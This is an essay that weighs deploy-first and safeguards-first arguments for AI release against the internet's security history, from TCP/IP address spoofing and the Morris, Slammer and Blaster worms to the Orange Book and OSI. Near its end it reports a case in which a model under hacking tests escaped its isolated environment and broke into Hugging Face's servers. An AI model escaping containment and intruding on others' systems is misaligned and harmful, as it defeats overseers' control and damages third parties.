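# Deploy First or Safeguards First: What the Internet's Security History Shows About Releasing AI

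## How the internet spread before it was secured, and how AI models are released

Researchers built the internet from the late 1960s onward for their own use, and the general public arrived in the 1990s. Much of today's protection, such as encryption of ordinary web traffic, became common only after that, in some cases about twenty years after. People draw opposite lessons from this history for artificial intelligence. Supporters of the safeguards-first position see it as a warning, and want developers to put stated protections in place and test them before releasing AI widely. Supporters of the deploy-first position point out that the internet succeeded, and would release AI early and fix safety problems as use reveals them.

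### A network of colleagues

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) put into operation in late 1969 so that distant researchers could share computers. An informal group of graduate students wrote its first protocol for communication between machines, a set of rules for how messages are formatted and what a machine does when it receives one. The protocol assumed a single uniform network, but by the early 1970s DARPA was building radio and satellite networks that did not fit it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how two new protocols solved the problem. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses and routes small packets of data, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) turns a run of packets into a reliable stream. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET's operators permanently replaced the old protocol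 with TCP/IP.

They could change the network over on a single day because it was small. About 200 host computers appeared in a network database in 1982, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors. By early 1987 there were about 20,000, and by early 1989 more than 60,000, on over 500 networks with no one in charge of the whole. Nobody could have ordered the owners of that many machines to do the same.

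Each site was responsible for its own security, because DARPA saw its job as research and universities were thought to know best how much protection their computers needed. Early users did consider security. Bucknall and colleagues quote one who argued that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky", partly because walls would impede the flow of information and partly because skilled colleagues would climb them anyway.

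### What a missing identity check allows

At the end of the 1980s, the network researcher Steve Bellovin published a list of security flaws in the TCP/IP protocols. One of them shows how the protocols relied on trust among colleagues. Every packet carries its sender's address, but the sending machine fills in that address itself, and nothing in basic TCP/IP checks it.

Suppose a university has two computers, A and B, and B's manager has put A on a list of trusted hosts, so that people logged in on A can run commands on B without a password. An attacker on a third machine sends B a request to open a connection, with A's address in the sender field. B's reply goes to the real A, so the attacker never sees it. B accepts the connection only if the other side sends back a number contained in that reply, but the systems of the time chose those numbers in a predictable way. The attacker guesses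 the number, keeps A too busy to reject the connection, and sends a command, which B runs without asking for a password, as if it had come from A.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. GAO and the newspapers called it a virus, but specialists call such a program a worm, because it spreads on its own, whereas a virus attaches itself to other programs. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had helped to fight the worm, described how it worked.

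The worm had several ways into a machine. One was sendmail, the program that routed mail on most of the affected systems. Many copies had a debugging option switched on that let a remote sender put commands where the recipient's address should go. Another was fingerd, which answered queries about a machine's users. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each query and did not check the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and on one common type of computer the excess overwrote the location of the next instruction, so the machine ran the worm's code. The worm also guessed passwords, first from account names, then from a list of 432 words, then from the machine's own spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that it guessed over half their passwords. Finally, it used lists of trusted hosts to reach any machine that accepted logins from its current one without a password.

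The sendmail option and the missing length check were vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working way of using one, in this case the oversized query. A patch is an update that removes the flaw. At least one of these flaws was already known. The machines ran Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, and according to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, part of an account of the incident hosted at MIT, several people had already told Berkeley that the debugging option was on by default. The next release still shipped with it on.

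Copies of Morris's program accumulated until machines slowed to a halt, though it destroyed no files. Copies were supposed to check whether another copy was already running and have one of the two quit, but one in seven skipped the check. Programmers at Berkeley sent out a first sendmail patch before six the next morning. By then many sites had disconnected from the network and so could not receive it, and machines with only the sendmail fix were reinfected through fingerd. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release. Soon afterwards DARPA set up a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to coordinate responses to such incidents.

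Accounts of the worm usually say it infected 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because no organization had the job of counting. GAO explained in 1989 that the number reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's machines, which someone then applied to the whole network of about 60,000. Other sites may have had a different share of vulnerable machines. Yet by 2003 GAO's own testimony to Congress gave the 10 percent figure without qualification. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000. Because these estimates differ by up to a factor of six, the worm is better evidence of how an attack could spread than of how much of the network it reached.

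### The public arrives, and the worms of 2000 to 2004

In the 1980s, TCP/IP had a serious rival in OSI, a complete suite of network protocols that international standards bodies were drafting with the backing of governments and large manufacturers. The standards bodies aimed to finish the specifications before anyone built working versions, while TCP/IP's developers tested and revised running software. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were doing their own work over TCP/IP email. The World Wide Web appeared in 1991, and the last restrictions on commercial traffic ended in 1995. Most of the new users were not academics, and shops wanted to take payments from them over protocols that still had no general way to check who was at the other end.

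The attacks that followed were much larger than Morris's. The "Love Bug" of May 2000 spread by email and relied on people opening it. Code Red, in July 2001, spread without any human action and infected over 359,000 machines in a day. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, was the fastest. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The study's monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which is a minimum because a programming mistake in the worm kept them from detecting some infected machines. Network operators began to block the worm's traffic within the hour, but by then it had infected almost all the vulnerable machines.

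Slammer had no destructive instructions either, but its traffic alone reportedly stopped cash machines, forced flight cancellations and shut down an emergency call center. Microsoft had published the patch six months earlier.

The Blaster worm is the clearest case of a difficulty with fixing software after release, which is that many people may not install the fix. *Information Security*, Robert Dacey's 2003 testimony to Congress for GAO, gives the dates. On 28 June 2003 a research group told Microsoft about a vulnerability in Windows. Microsoft announced it and released a patch on 16 July, and nine days later another group published code that exploited the flaw. On 11 August someone launched Blaster, which reportedly infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in its first 36 hours. The discoverers, Microsoft and the computer emergency response team had all acted much as one would want,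 but tens of thousands of people still had not installed the patch.

The interval between a patch's release and the worm that exploited the flaw was also shrinking. *Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, which Culp gave for Microsoft after the Sasser worm of 2004, lists 26 days for Blaster and 17 for Sasser. It also lists "hundreds of days" for Nimda, a worm of September 2001, but Dacey says that the patch had come out only the month before. Nimda attacked in several ways, so they may have been counting from different patches. Even without Nimda, the interval fell from six months for Slammer to 17 days for Sasser, though this trend rests on only three worms.

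Spafford thought the internet was, by some measures, less resistant to attack in 2003 than in 1988. In 1988, a mixture of operating systems had limited the Morris worm to at most a tenth of the machines, and professionals had run most of them. By 2003, far more machines ran the same software, and most of their owners had little or no training. Programmers were still shipping the same kind of unchecked memory buffers that had let the Morris worm in through fingerd. Jason Healey, who helped restore an investment bank's systems after the Slammer worm, cites an estimate in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that the worms of 1999 to 2004 caused over $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars.

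### Three ways to release an AI model

AI models such as those behind chatbots consist mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so what a developer can still change after release depends mostly on who holds the weights.

Safeguards are the measures developers use to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, limit access, and train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusals are trained into the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. The other safeguards are separate systems that work only where somebody runs them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it corresponds roughly to an exploit. The correspondence is weaker for patches. Adding a length check to fingerd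 closes that hole, but a developer who trains a model against one jailbreak usually can't show that a reworded version will fail.

Most people use AI models through hosted access. The model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website, an app, or an interface (an API) that lets other companies' software call the model. The developer can tighten a filter, close an account, retrain the model, replace it overnight or withdraw it. A fix takes effect for every user at once, without the delay that left machines open to Slammer for six months. However, the developer cannot take back what the model has already produced, and customers who have built products on the model have to accept each change. Because a hosted model runs in a known place, a government can also intervene. Healey mentions a brief federal shutdown in 2026 of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models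 from the AI company Anthropic.

With limited access, the developer opens the model only to selected users, perhaps security firms, academic researchers or a government testing body. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer keeps all the control it has with hosted access and also knows who the users are. If the selected users receive the weights themselves, the main restraint on them is a license. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week copies were circulating publicly.

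The third way is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. People can then run it on their own machines, study it, adapt it and go on using it if the developer goes out of business. The developer can publish a better version later, but it cannot make anyone switch, see users' requests, close their accounts or recall downloaded copies. Further training can also weaken the model's refusals. Windows had a similar problem in 2003, when a fix existed but reached only the people who installed it. Releasing weights is so hard to reverse because someone who keeps a model for its weak safeguards has no reason to replace it, whereas the owners of the machines that Blaster hit had every reason to want the patch.

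*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, uses the early internet as an example of how early design choices persist. It adds that AI differs from the internet in several ways, including that AI systems can be tested in isolation and their deployment can be controlled more closely. The point about control is right for hosted models but much less so for models released with open weights, so each kind of release has to be compared with the internet separately.

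The internet grew from 200 machines to 60,000 without any one organization being responsible for it, and its protocols were already in place when the public arrived. Nobody ever decided to release it to the world. AI developers do make that decision for each model, and they can still choose whether to keep it on a server, limit it to selected users or let anyone download it. They therefore face the question of what conditions a powerful technology should meet before it is released widely.

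## How each side uses the internet's history

Both sides of the debate over whether to deploy AI first or build safeguards first often cite the internet's history. They mostly agree on what happened but emphasize different events. Supporters of safeguards-first usually start with the protocols of the 1970s, which were designed for trusted users, and the Morris worm. Supporters of deploy-first usually start with the 1990s, when the US government opened the network to business and mostly left it alone. Nearly all of these writers favor a particular policy, so their accounts are better evidence of how each side reasons than of what happened.

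### Lock-in

Bommasani and colleagues give the most careful safeguards-first version in their report for California's governor. They support no particular bill. Their argument from the internet goes roughly like this:

1. The internet's designers chose its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another.
2. Those choices persisted after the community changed, and they made security more costly for everyone who came later. This is path dependence: early choices become expensive to reverse once other people have built on them.
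3. For a while, experts knew about the risks and governments could have acted. They did not, and the opportunity passed.
4. AI is now in a similar early period.
5. Governments and developers should therefore assess risks now and build safety into early designs, even against harms that nobody has yet observed.

The first premise is solid, and the missing check on a packet's sender address is a good example. For the third, Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article in a computing journal that documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. They then turn to the Morris worm. Morris was the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and he received probation, a fine and community service. They think this was the wrong kind of response, because a prosecution deals with one person after the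 fact and leaves the weaknesses in place.

The worm supports their second premise less well than they suggest. It spread through errors in sendmail and fingerd, which programmers fixed within days. The design of TCP/IP didn't force anyone to write an unchecked memory buffer. Programmers kept writing them, as Spafford complained in 2003, but a vendor can drop that habit without waiting for the rest of the network. The sender-address problem is a much better case of lock-in, since one machine cannot fix it alone. The 1976 article has a similar weakness as evidence, because it described a difficulty in operating systems, not networks. It shows that experts knew computers were insecure, but not that a cheap way to secure the network existed at the time. Bommasani and colleagues do not estimate what one would have cost or how much growth it would have delayed.

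They say that the principle of acting early applies equally to AI, even though its developers have more control. That control matters more than they allow, and it supports both sides. If a developer can still withdraw a model next year, the opportunity to act stays open longer than it did for the internet, so there is less urgency. But somebody can also set conditions, which nobody could do for the internet.

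Their recommendations are also milder than a strict safeguards-first position. They favor transparency, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harms that occur after release, on the grounds that no policy can prevent every harm. They are responding to what an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless measures if they act on thin evidence, but may be too late if they wait for strong evidence.

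### The habit of patching

Jen Easterly, who directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), drew a different lesson in November 2023. She said that the industry had "normalized a world where technology products come off the line full of vulnerabilities" and then expected consumers to patch them (Ljunggren, *AI threat demands new approach to security designs*, Reuters). She said that this could not continue with AI because it "is too powerful, it is moving too fast".

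Easterly's complaint doesn't depend on lock-in. Even if vendors can repair every flaw, customers still have to install the repairs, and they often don't. The Blaster worm is strong evidence for this, since it spread through machines whose owners had had nearly four weeks to install the patch.

How far Easterly's argument applies to AI depends on the kind of release. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the habit she describes has largely disappeared there. It remains for open-weight models and for AI software that customers run themselves. Her point about speed applies to every kind of release, though she gave no measurement of it in the interview. Easterly supported security work both before and after release. On the day she spoke, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines for the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI systems. Her agency was already pressing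 makers of ordinary software to build security in.

### Permission and growth

For the deploy-first side, Adam Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, makes the fullest use of the history. His subject is government permission. His argument is roughly:

1. For most of the twentieth century, US regulators controlled telephones and broadcasting through licenses, price controls and other approvals. Consumers got few choices, high prices and little innovation.
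2. Computer and software companies were "born free" of such rules. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no license to launch a product, and their industry advanced faster.
3. In the 1990s the government extended this freedom to the internet.
4. The digital economy grew to $2.41 trillion of value added by 2021, or 10.3 percent of US gross domestic product, and 8.0 million jobs.
5. Governments should therefore treat AI as they treated the internet.

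For the first premise, he gives the example of DuMont, which hoped to become a nationwide television network in the 1950s. Federal licensing rules held it back, and viewers waited another thirty years for a fourth national network. For the third, he points to three decisions. The Clinton administration opened the network to commercial use. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barely mentioned the internet except in Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. And in 1997 the White House published a *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead.

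Under this policy, which Thierer calls permissionless innovation, people may release new products without approval, and the government steps in when someone shows that a product does harm. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which he says regulators treat a new product as "guilty until proven innocent". He accepts that AI needs some safeguards, but would look for them in private standards, product recalls, consumer protection law and the courts. Bommasani and colleagues also expect courts to fill the gap where legislatures have not acted. Thierer is content with that, but they consider lawsuits slow and piecemeal.

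Thierer (2024) turned the argument into a proposal the following year in testimony to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. Congress would declare a "learning period", a moratorium on new agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes specific to AI, and would override conflicting state laws. Meanwhile, the government's 439 departments would check whether their existing rules already covered the problems people had raised. Thierer also argued that China will win if fear slows American AI. The internet's history cannot support that argument, because the American internet industry had no comparable foreign rival in the 1990s.

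The contrast between telephones and computers is the strongest part of Thierer's case. The growth figure is weaker because it covers the whole digital economy, and computing became cheaper and more useful for many reasons besides US regulation. The figure also doesn't show how much of the growth would have survived a modest security requirement. A rule against shipping software with known security holes is very different from requiring a license to operate a television station, and Thierer's evidence is mostly about the second kind of rule.

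By his own account, only government agencies, university researchers and a handful of other large organizations could use the internet before the 1990s, and only for noncommercial purposes. The public waited more than twenty years, so the internet is a poor example of immediate open release. The wait is also a warning to the safeguards-first side, because delay helps only if someone uses the time to build protections, and those decades of restricted use did not produce the missing ones.

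Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, and the technology writer Afua Bruce dispute Thierer's premise that rules hold innovation back. They wrote *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025) just after the Senate had dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, much like one Thierer had proposed. Their main example is zero trust architecture. Older networks trusted anyone who had got inside, but a zero trust system trusts no request until it has checked who is asking and what they may do. Stewart Gloster and Bruce credit guidance from the US standards agency NIST and government purchasing policies with spurring zero trust. They also cite a federal law that made agencies map their systems and monitor security, and a California law that made companies disclose data breaches.

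These examples show that companies can innovate under rules. But Stewart Gloster and Bruce also say that cloud computing, remote work and global supply chains had destroyed the old model, so engineers would have needed something new even without a mandate. The rules they praise were also all retrofits, meaning they added security after the internet was in wide use and people already depended on it. A supporter of deploy-first could cite them to argue that regulators can wait and still do some good.

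A related lesson concerns openness. Vinton Cerf, who co-invented TCP/IP, thinks that the internet "only worked because it was going to be distributed to begin with", according to NDTV's *The Man Who Helped Invent The Internet*. Universities, government laboratories and companies all adopted the same protocols, and he wants similar common standards for AI systems. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that open AI models would develop as Linux had. Linux is an operating system whose code anyone can use and change, and it overtook the closed versions of Unix that large companies had built. Zuckerberg's comparison bears directly on open weights because it is about letting others have the model itself. Cerf's is about how systems communicate, and a developer can follow a common standard while keeping its model on its own servers. Neither comparison shows whether openness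 makes software safer or when a model is ready for release.

### Waiting for evidence of new risk

Martin Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, uses the internet's security problems to argue for restraint in regulating AI. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. His test for regulation is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it, and he requires that the new risk be of a kind existing policy cannot handle. He says internet worms met this test. They were a new kind of threat, and they made countries that relied more heavily on computers more vulnerable than others, so governments had to change their approach.

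He then argues that AI has not passed this test, because existing rules for computer systems already apply to it and claims about its additional risks are mostly hypothetical. He adds that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 language model too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". He concludes that governments should study and understand marginal risk before they make new rules.

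Bommasani and colleagues also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, so both sides accept that test. They disagree about what to do while the evidence is inconclusive. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to require disclosures and reports that would produce better evidence, while Casado would keep the existing rules until that evidence exists.

Casado's own example is the Morris worm. On 1 November 1988, the day before its release, a large internet worm was a hypothetical risk, and a government that applied his test would have done nothing about it. Waiting did fairly little harm in that case, since most sites recovered within days, and the worm led DARPA to set up an emergency response team. This is the best case for learning from use. But even with that evidence available, far larger worms spread through the same kinds of programming error a dozen years later. The response to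 the first worm had improved emergency handling much more than it improved the software. Casado's position requires that evidence arrive before the damage is too great and that people act on it when it does. The history gives some support to the first condition and rather little to the second.

### What one of the internet's architects thinks

David Clark, a senior research scientist at MIT who worked on the internet's design from the 1970s, doesn't fully agree with either side. *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026) reports a July interview in which he would "say without apology" that the internet's benefits have outweighed the bad parts. He also says that its designers never fully solved the problem of identity. An email address is poorly protected, and "I can pretend to be you and fool people". Developers now face the same problem with AI agents, systems that take actions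 for a user, because people need to know whose agent they are dealing with and whether they could sue if it harmed them.

Clark thinks regulators came to the internet too late and knew too little about it. He believes governments are moving faster on AI partly because they remember this. In the 1970s, he says, the designers were "just twelve dudes in a room". They included someone from the National Security Agency, and the Defense Department paid for the work, but the public had no interest. So a lack of government involvement can't explain why the designers left identity unsolved.

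Two of his observations count against the lock-in argument. He expected hackers, but did not foresee a few companies gaining enough market power to manipulate users on a large scale. A safety test before release would have missed this because nobody knew to test for it. He also doubts that AI will settle on one dominant system. People have to be on Facebook to connect with each other there, but one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. If he is right, users can leave an unsafe AI product more easily than they could leave the internet's protocols. This is less true for companies that have built products on a particular model, and for shared standards that many AI systems adopt.

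### The pacing debate of 2026

The safeguards-first reading reappeared in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Lyron Andrews, who teaches security, replied in *What's missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* (2026), published by the training company Pluralsight. Security specialists want a system to keep secrets (confidentiality), prevent tampering (integrity) and keep working (availability). Andrews argues that the internet's founders designed only for availability. They used checksums to detect accidental errors, but nothing to stop a person from forging a message. Engineers later added encryption, digital signatures and firewalls to a system whose designers had assumed good faith.

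He sees the same pattern in AI, where companies compete on capability, speed and scale, and add transparency and explanation afterward through governance frameworks. His piece is an argument, and he acknowledges that his trade depends on insecurity. Some of the history is also imprecise. He traces the internet to a wish for communications that could survive a nuclear strike, which was the aim of Paul Baran's work at the RAND Corporation but not of ARPANET. The mistake does little to weaken his argument, since neither project required defenses against a dishonest user.

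His boldest claim is that the industry has "not once" built hard-to-sell security into its foundations during a competitive race. He offers this as a reason to take the signers seriously, but admits it is also a reason to doubt that companies will do what the signers ask.

Andrews also cites an incident from that month that bears on whether AI can be tested in isolation, supposedly one of its advantages over the internet, which helps only if the isolation holds. OpenAI was testing a model's hacking ability with its guardrails off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The model found an unknown vulnerability in third-party software, got out, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also makes Casado's 2024 remark about minimal effects outdated, though it happened during a company's internal test, before any public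 release.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually some international coordination that would include China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him and that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

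Commentators on the essay either used the internet's history in a new way or did not mention it. A Turkish business columnist wrote in Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ yarışında frene basmak mümkün mü?* (roughly, "Is it possible to brake in the AI race?") that from the Industrial Revolution to the internet age people assumed that faster technology was better, and that AI may be the first technology to put this in doubt. The columnist places the internet in the period when speed seemed safe, whereas Andrews treats it as a precedent for the danger.

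On the other side, Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) cites GPT-2, which OpenAI partly withheld over safety fears in 2019, when Amodei was its research director. Because those fears came to little, the article asks for better evidence for the new ones. It also raises the suspicion that limits would protect large firms that can afford to comply. That suspicion is reasonable, but the inference from GPT-2 is weak, because a false alarm about one model is some evidence about the people who raised it and very little about a far more capable model seven years later.

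James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute makes a conditional case for deploying first. In a passage reposted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, he says that people who do not expect super-advanced AI soon can treat AI models in a more "normal" way, as sources of competition. Citing Thierer, he objects to an informal national security review that can delay a model's release with little public explanation, a delay that a rich company may survive but a startup may not. He still wants targeted rules for government systems and sensitive data.

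### Facts and values

"The internet won" and "the internet is insecure" can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Clark and Thierer compare the internet with having no such network, or with the regulated telephone system, and it is far better than either. Bommasani and colleagues and Andrews compare it with a hypothetical internet that had better security from the start. The size of the internet's benefits and losses doesn't show whether better security was possible at a reasonable price without giving up those benefits.

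The main factual disagreement is whether a more secure internet would have spread as widely. Thierer's view implies that security requirements would have slowed its spread a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues' argument holds only if the delay would have been small, or at least worth it. OSI's defeat by TCP/IP is some evidence for Thierer, though OSI's committees wanted to finish a complete specification first, and security was only part of that.

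The two sides also disagree about how AI will develop. People who expect models to improve gradually can hope to see small harms before large ones, as the Morris worm came before Slammer, but people who expect sudden jumps in capability cannot count on such a warning. The two sides also disagree about whether a developer can undo a bad release, which depends on whether the developer hosts the model or has published the weights.

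Better evidence would narrow these disputes but not end them. Even if everyone agreed on how much damage a six-month delay for testing would prevent and how much medical benefit it would postpone, Thierer would still want whoever proposes the delay to justify it, because he counts the treatments patients did not get as a real harm that regulators tend to ignore. Easterly would want the vendor to justify the release, because customers are harmed by its mistakes. Part of their disagreement is about who should bear harm they did not choose. The cash machine customers and airline passengers affected by Slammer in 2003 had no say in whether anyone installed Microsoft's patch, and many of them had probably also benefited from the internet.

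## Attempts to build security in before release

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet's history to argue for putting safeguards first, which assumes that a more secure alternative was available early on. That assumption can't be tested directly, but governments and companies did make serious attempts to settle security, or at least the full design, before release. The reasons those attempts failed are some evidence of how a more secure internet would have fared.

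### The Orange Book

In the early 1970s the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer without secrets leaking between them. An expert panel estimated that not having such systems cost $100 million a year. The Air Force began funding a redesign of Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made security a basic goal. But some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully funded the project, and it collapsed in 1976.

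The Defense Department then changed its approach so that companies would design the systems and the government would grade them. A new center at the National Security Agency (NSA) published its grading criteria in August 1983, in a volume that became known as the Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a firsthand account by Lipner, who commented on the drafts and later worked on a system meant for the top grade.

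Each grade adds to the one below it. Roger Schell, the center's deputy director, gave the examples in 1982, before the criteria were final.

| Grade | Name | What it adds | Schell's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing | Any unevaluated product |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users control who may read their files | Unix |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins and a record of each user's actions | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
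| B1 | Labeled security protection | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | A mainframe system modified for the military |
| B2 | Structured protection | Labels on everything, and a search for hidden ways to leak data | Multics, as the Air Force used it |
| B3 | Security domains | A small, tamper-resistant core that checks every access | The Multics redesign that the Air Force abandoned |
| A1 | Verified design | Mathematical verification of the design | Several government research systems |

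In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it, whereas a B1 system puts a label such as Secret on every file and every user, and the owner cannot override the labels. A B1 system also stops a program running for someone with a Top Secret clearance from writing into a Secret file, because a hostile program could otherwise copy Top Secret material where people with lower clearances could read it.

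The center's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to pass at C2, move on to B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems they thought the military really needed. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. Lipner's table counts 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, 15 of them at B2 or above, with some products counted more than once.

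### Digital's VAX security kernel

The VAX security kernel, from the computer maker Digital Equipment, never finished its evaluation. The kernel was a layer of software that made a single VAX computer behave like several separate machines and controlled what could pass between them. Customers could still run Digital's ordinary operating systems on top of it. Digital aimed for an A1 rating, so its engineers had to write a formal specification of the design and verify it. The builders reported in a retrospective that the kernel ran well enough for them to do much of their own development on it, although people often object that such systems are slow.

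Digital cancelled the project in 1990 because, Lipner says, the market was too small. No other major vendor had a high-grade evaluation under way after that. IBM had already built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, but had given it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

The cancellation is limited evidence about buyers, because Digital stopped before general sale. It relied on a forecast of demand made before the public reached the internet and before the large worms. Other evidence suggests the forecast was right, though. Lipner writes that by 1990 commercial customers plainly did not need the mandatory labels and would not use them. Even the military had trouble with them, and the Naval Research Laboratory found a label-based system for military messages almost unusable when it tried one. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, written in 2005,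 says high development costs and the small number of users kept such labels out of commercial products.

Evaluation also created disputes and extra work. The published criteria left out Schell's examples, so vendors and government evaluators argued about what the wording meant. One evaluator wrote that "security relevant" covered "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Vendors hired people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but that the vendors' own engineers did not use. IBM's RACF, which Schell had named as a C2 product, got only a C1 in 1984, reportedly because it didn't make sure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow the system too much, but a competing product did it and passed at C2.

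### What happened when the government required a grade

In 1987 a government committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This worked in that most major vendors submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation. Vendors completed 17 evaluations in 1994, compared with two or three a year in the 1980s. Features such as file permissions and activity logs are common today, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them without the policy.

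However, the products did not become much harder to attack. In the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers showed that evaluated commercial software did no better than other products. In 2014 the program's American successor announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify its cost. The C2 rule got vendors to pass a test, but the test mostly measured features and paperwork. A rule that made AI releases wait for testing would also be only as good as its tests.

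The higher grades might have done more. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, revisit a 1970s assessment that found significant vulnerabilities in Multics, though they consider it more secure than its contemporaries and than the systems of 2002. Its programmers wrote most of it in PL/I, which tracks the length of each piece of text, so errors like the missing length check in fingerd were rare. A commercial system had therefore largely avoided one of the weaknesses the Morris worm exploited, well before the worm appeared.

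But a network needs other protections too. Schaefer, an Orange Book contributor, points out in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the grades explicitly addressed standalone computers. An A1 computer on the internet would still have had no way to check whether the sender's address on a packet was genuine.

### Was OSI more secure?

OSI, the rival that lost to TCP/IP, began as an effort to make equipment from different manufacturers work together, not to improve security. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, traces the project to a 1977 proposal from the British computer industry, whose backers wanted common standards and hoped to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. People sometimes cite OSI as the secure internet that might have been, but its origins don't support this.

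Security also came late in the design of OSI. The committees published their reference model, which divides the work of a network into seven layers, in 1984 and a security architecture for it in 1989. The architecture described services such as authentication and encryption and the layers where designers could put them, but it did not specify working protocols. OSI's counterpart to IP let the sending machine fill in its own address, just as IP did, and made security fields optional.

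Bucknall and colleagues note that X.509 certificates, digital documents that tie an encryption key to a name, came out of the OSI work and remain fundamental to internet security. Browsers use them to check that a website is the one it claims to be. This suggests that a finished OSI might have handled identity better than the early internet did. But OSI's specifications were so complex that companies struggled to build products that worked together, and complex software usually has more flaws. Nobody ran OSI on a scale that would have attracted many attackers, so there is no good evidence that it was more secure than TCP/IP.

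Delay better explains OSI's failure. Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, many with products or national interests to protect. Computer engineers wanted each packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a connection first. They settled the argument by including both designs, which made the standard larger. Delegates even argued over whether to write "you will comply" or "you should comply". Meanwhile, people were already using TCP/IP. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) calls Russell's account pretty accurate but thinks it gives too little weight to this head start, which mattered because a network is more useful when more people are on it.

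According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States favored OSI and actively opposed adopting the internet, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology. In 1988 the US Commerce Department also ordered that computers bought by federal agencies after August 1990 comply with OSI, but that mandate faded within a few years.

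TCP/IP also had a mandate, and it succeeded. ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's Unix, and in 1983 it cut off any contractor who had not switched. ARPA controlled the network and had working software to offer, whereas the Commerce Department was telling agencies to buy late products for a network that few people used. OSI's failure is therefore good evidence against finishing a specification before anyone tries it, but it is little evidence on whether security itself slows adoption.

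### Export controls on cryptography

Companies already had strong encryption and wanted to sell it, but the US government treated it as a munition and required a license to export it, partly because the NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In the 1990s exporters could usually get approval only for weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student using borrowed computers took eight days to find the key protecting a Netscape browser session by trying possible values. The 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version had about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

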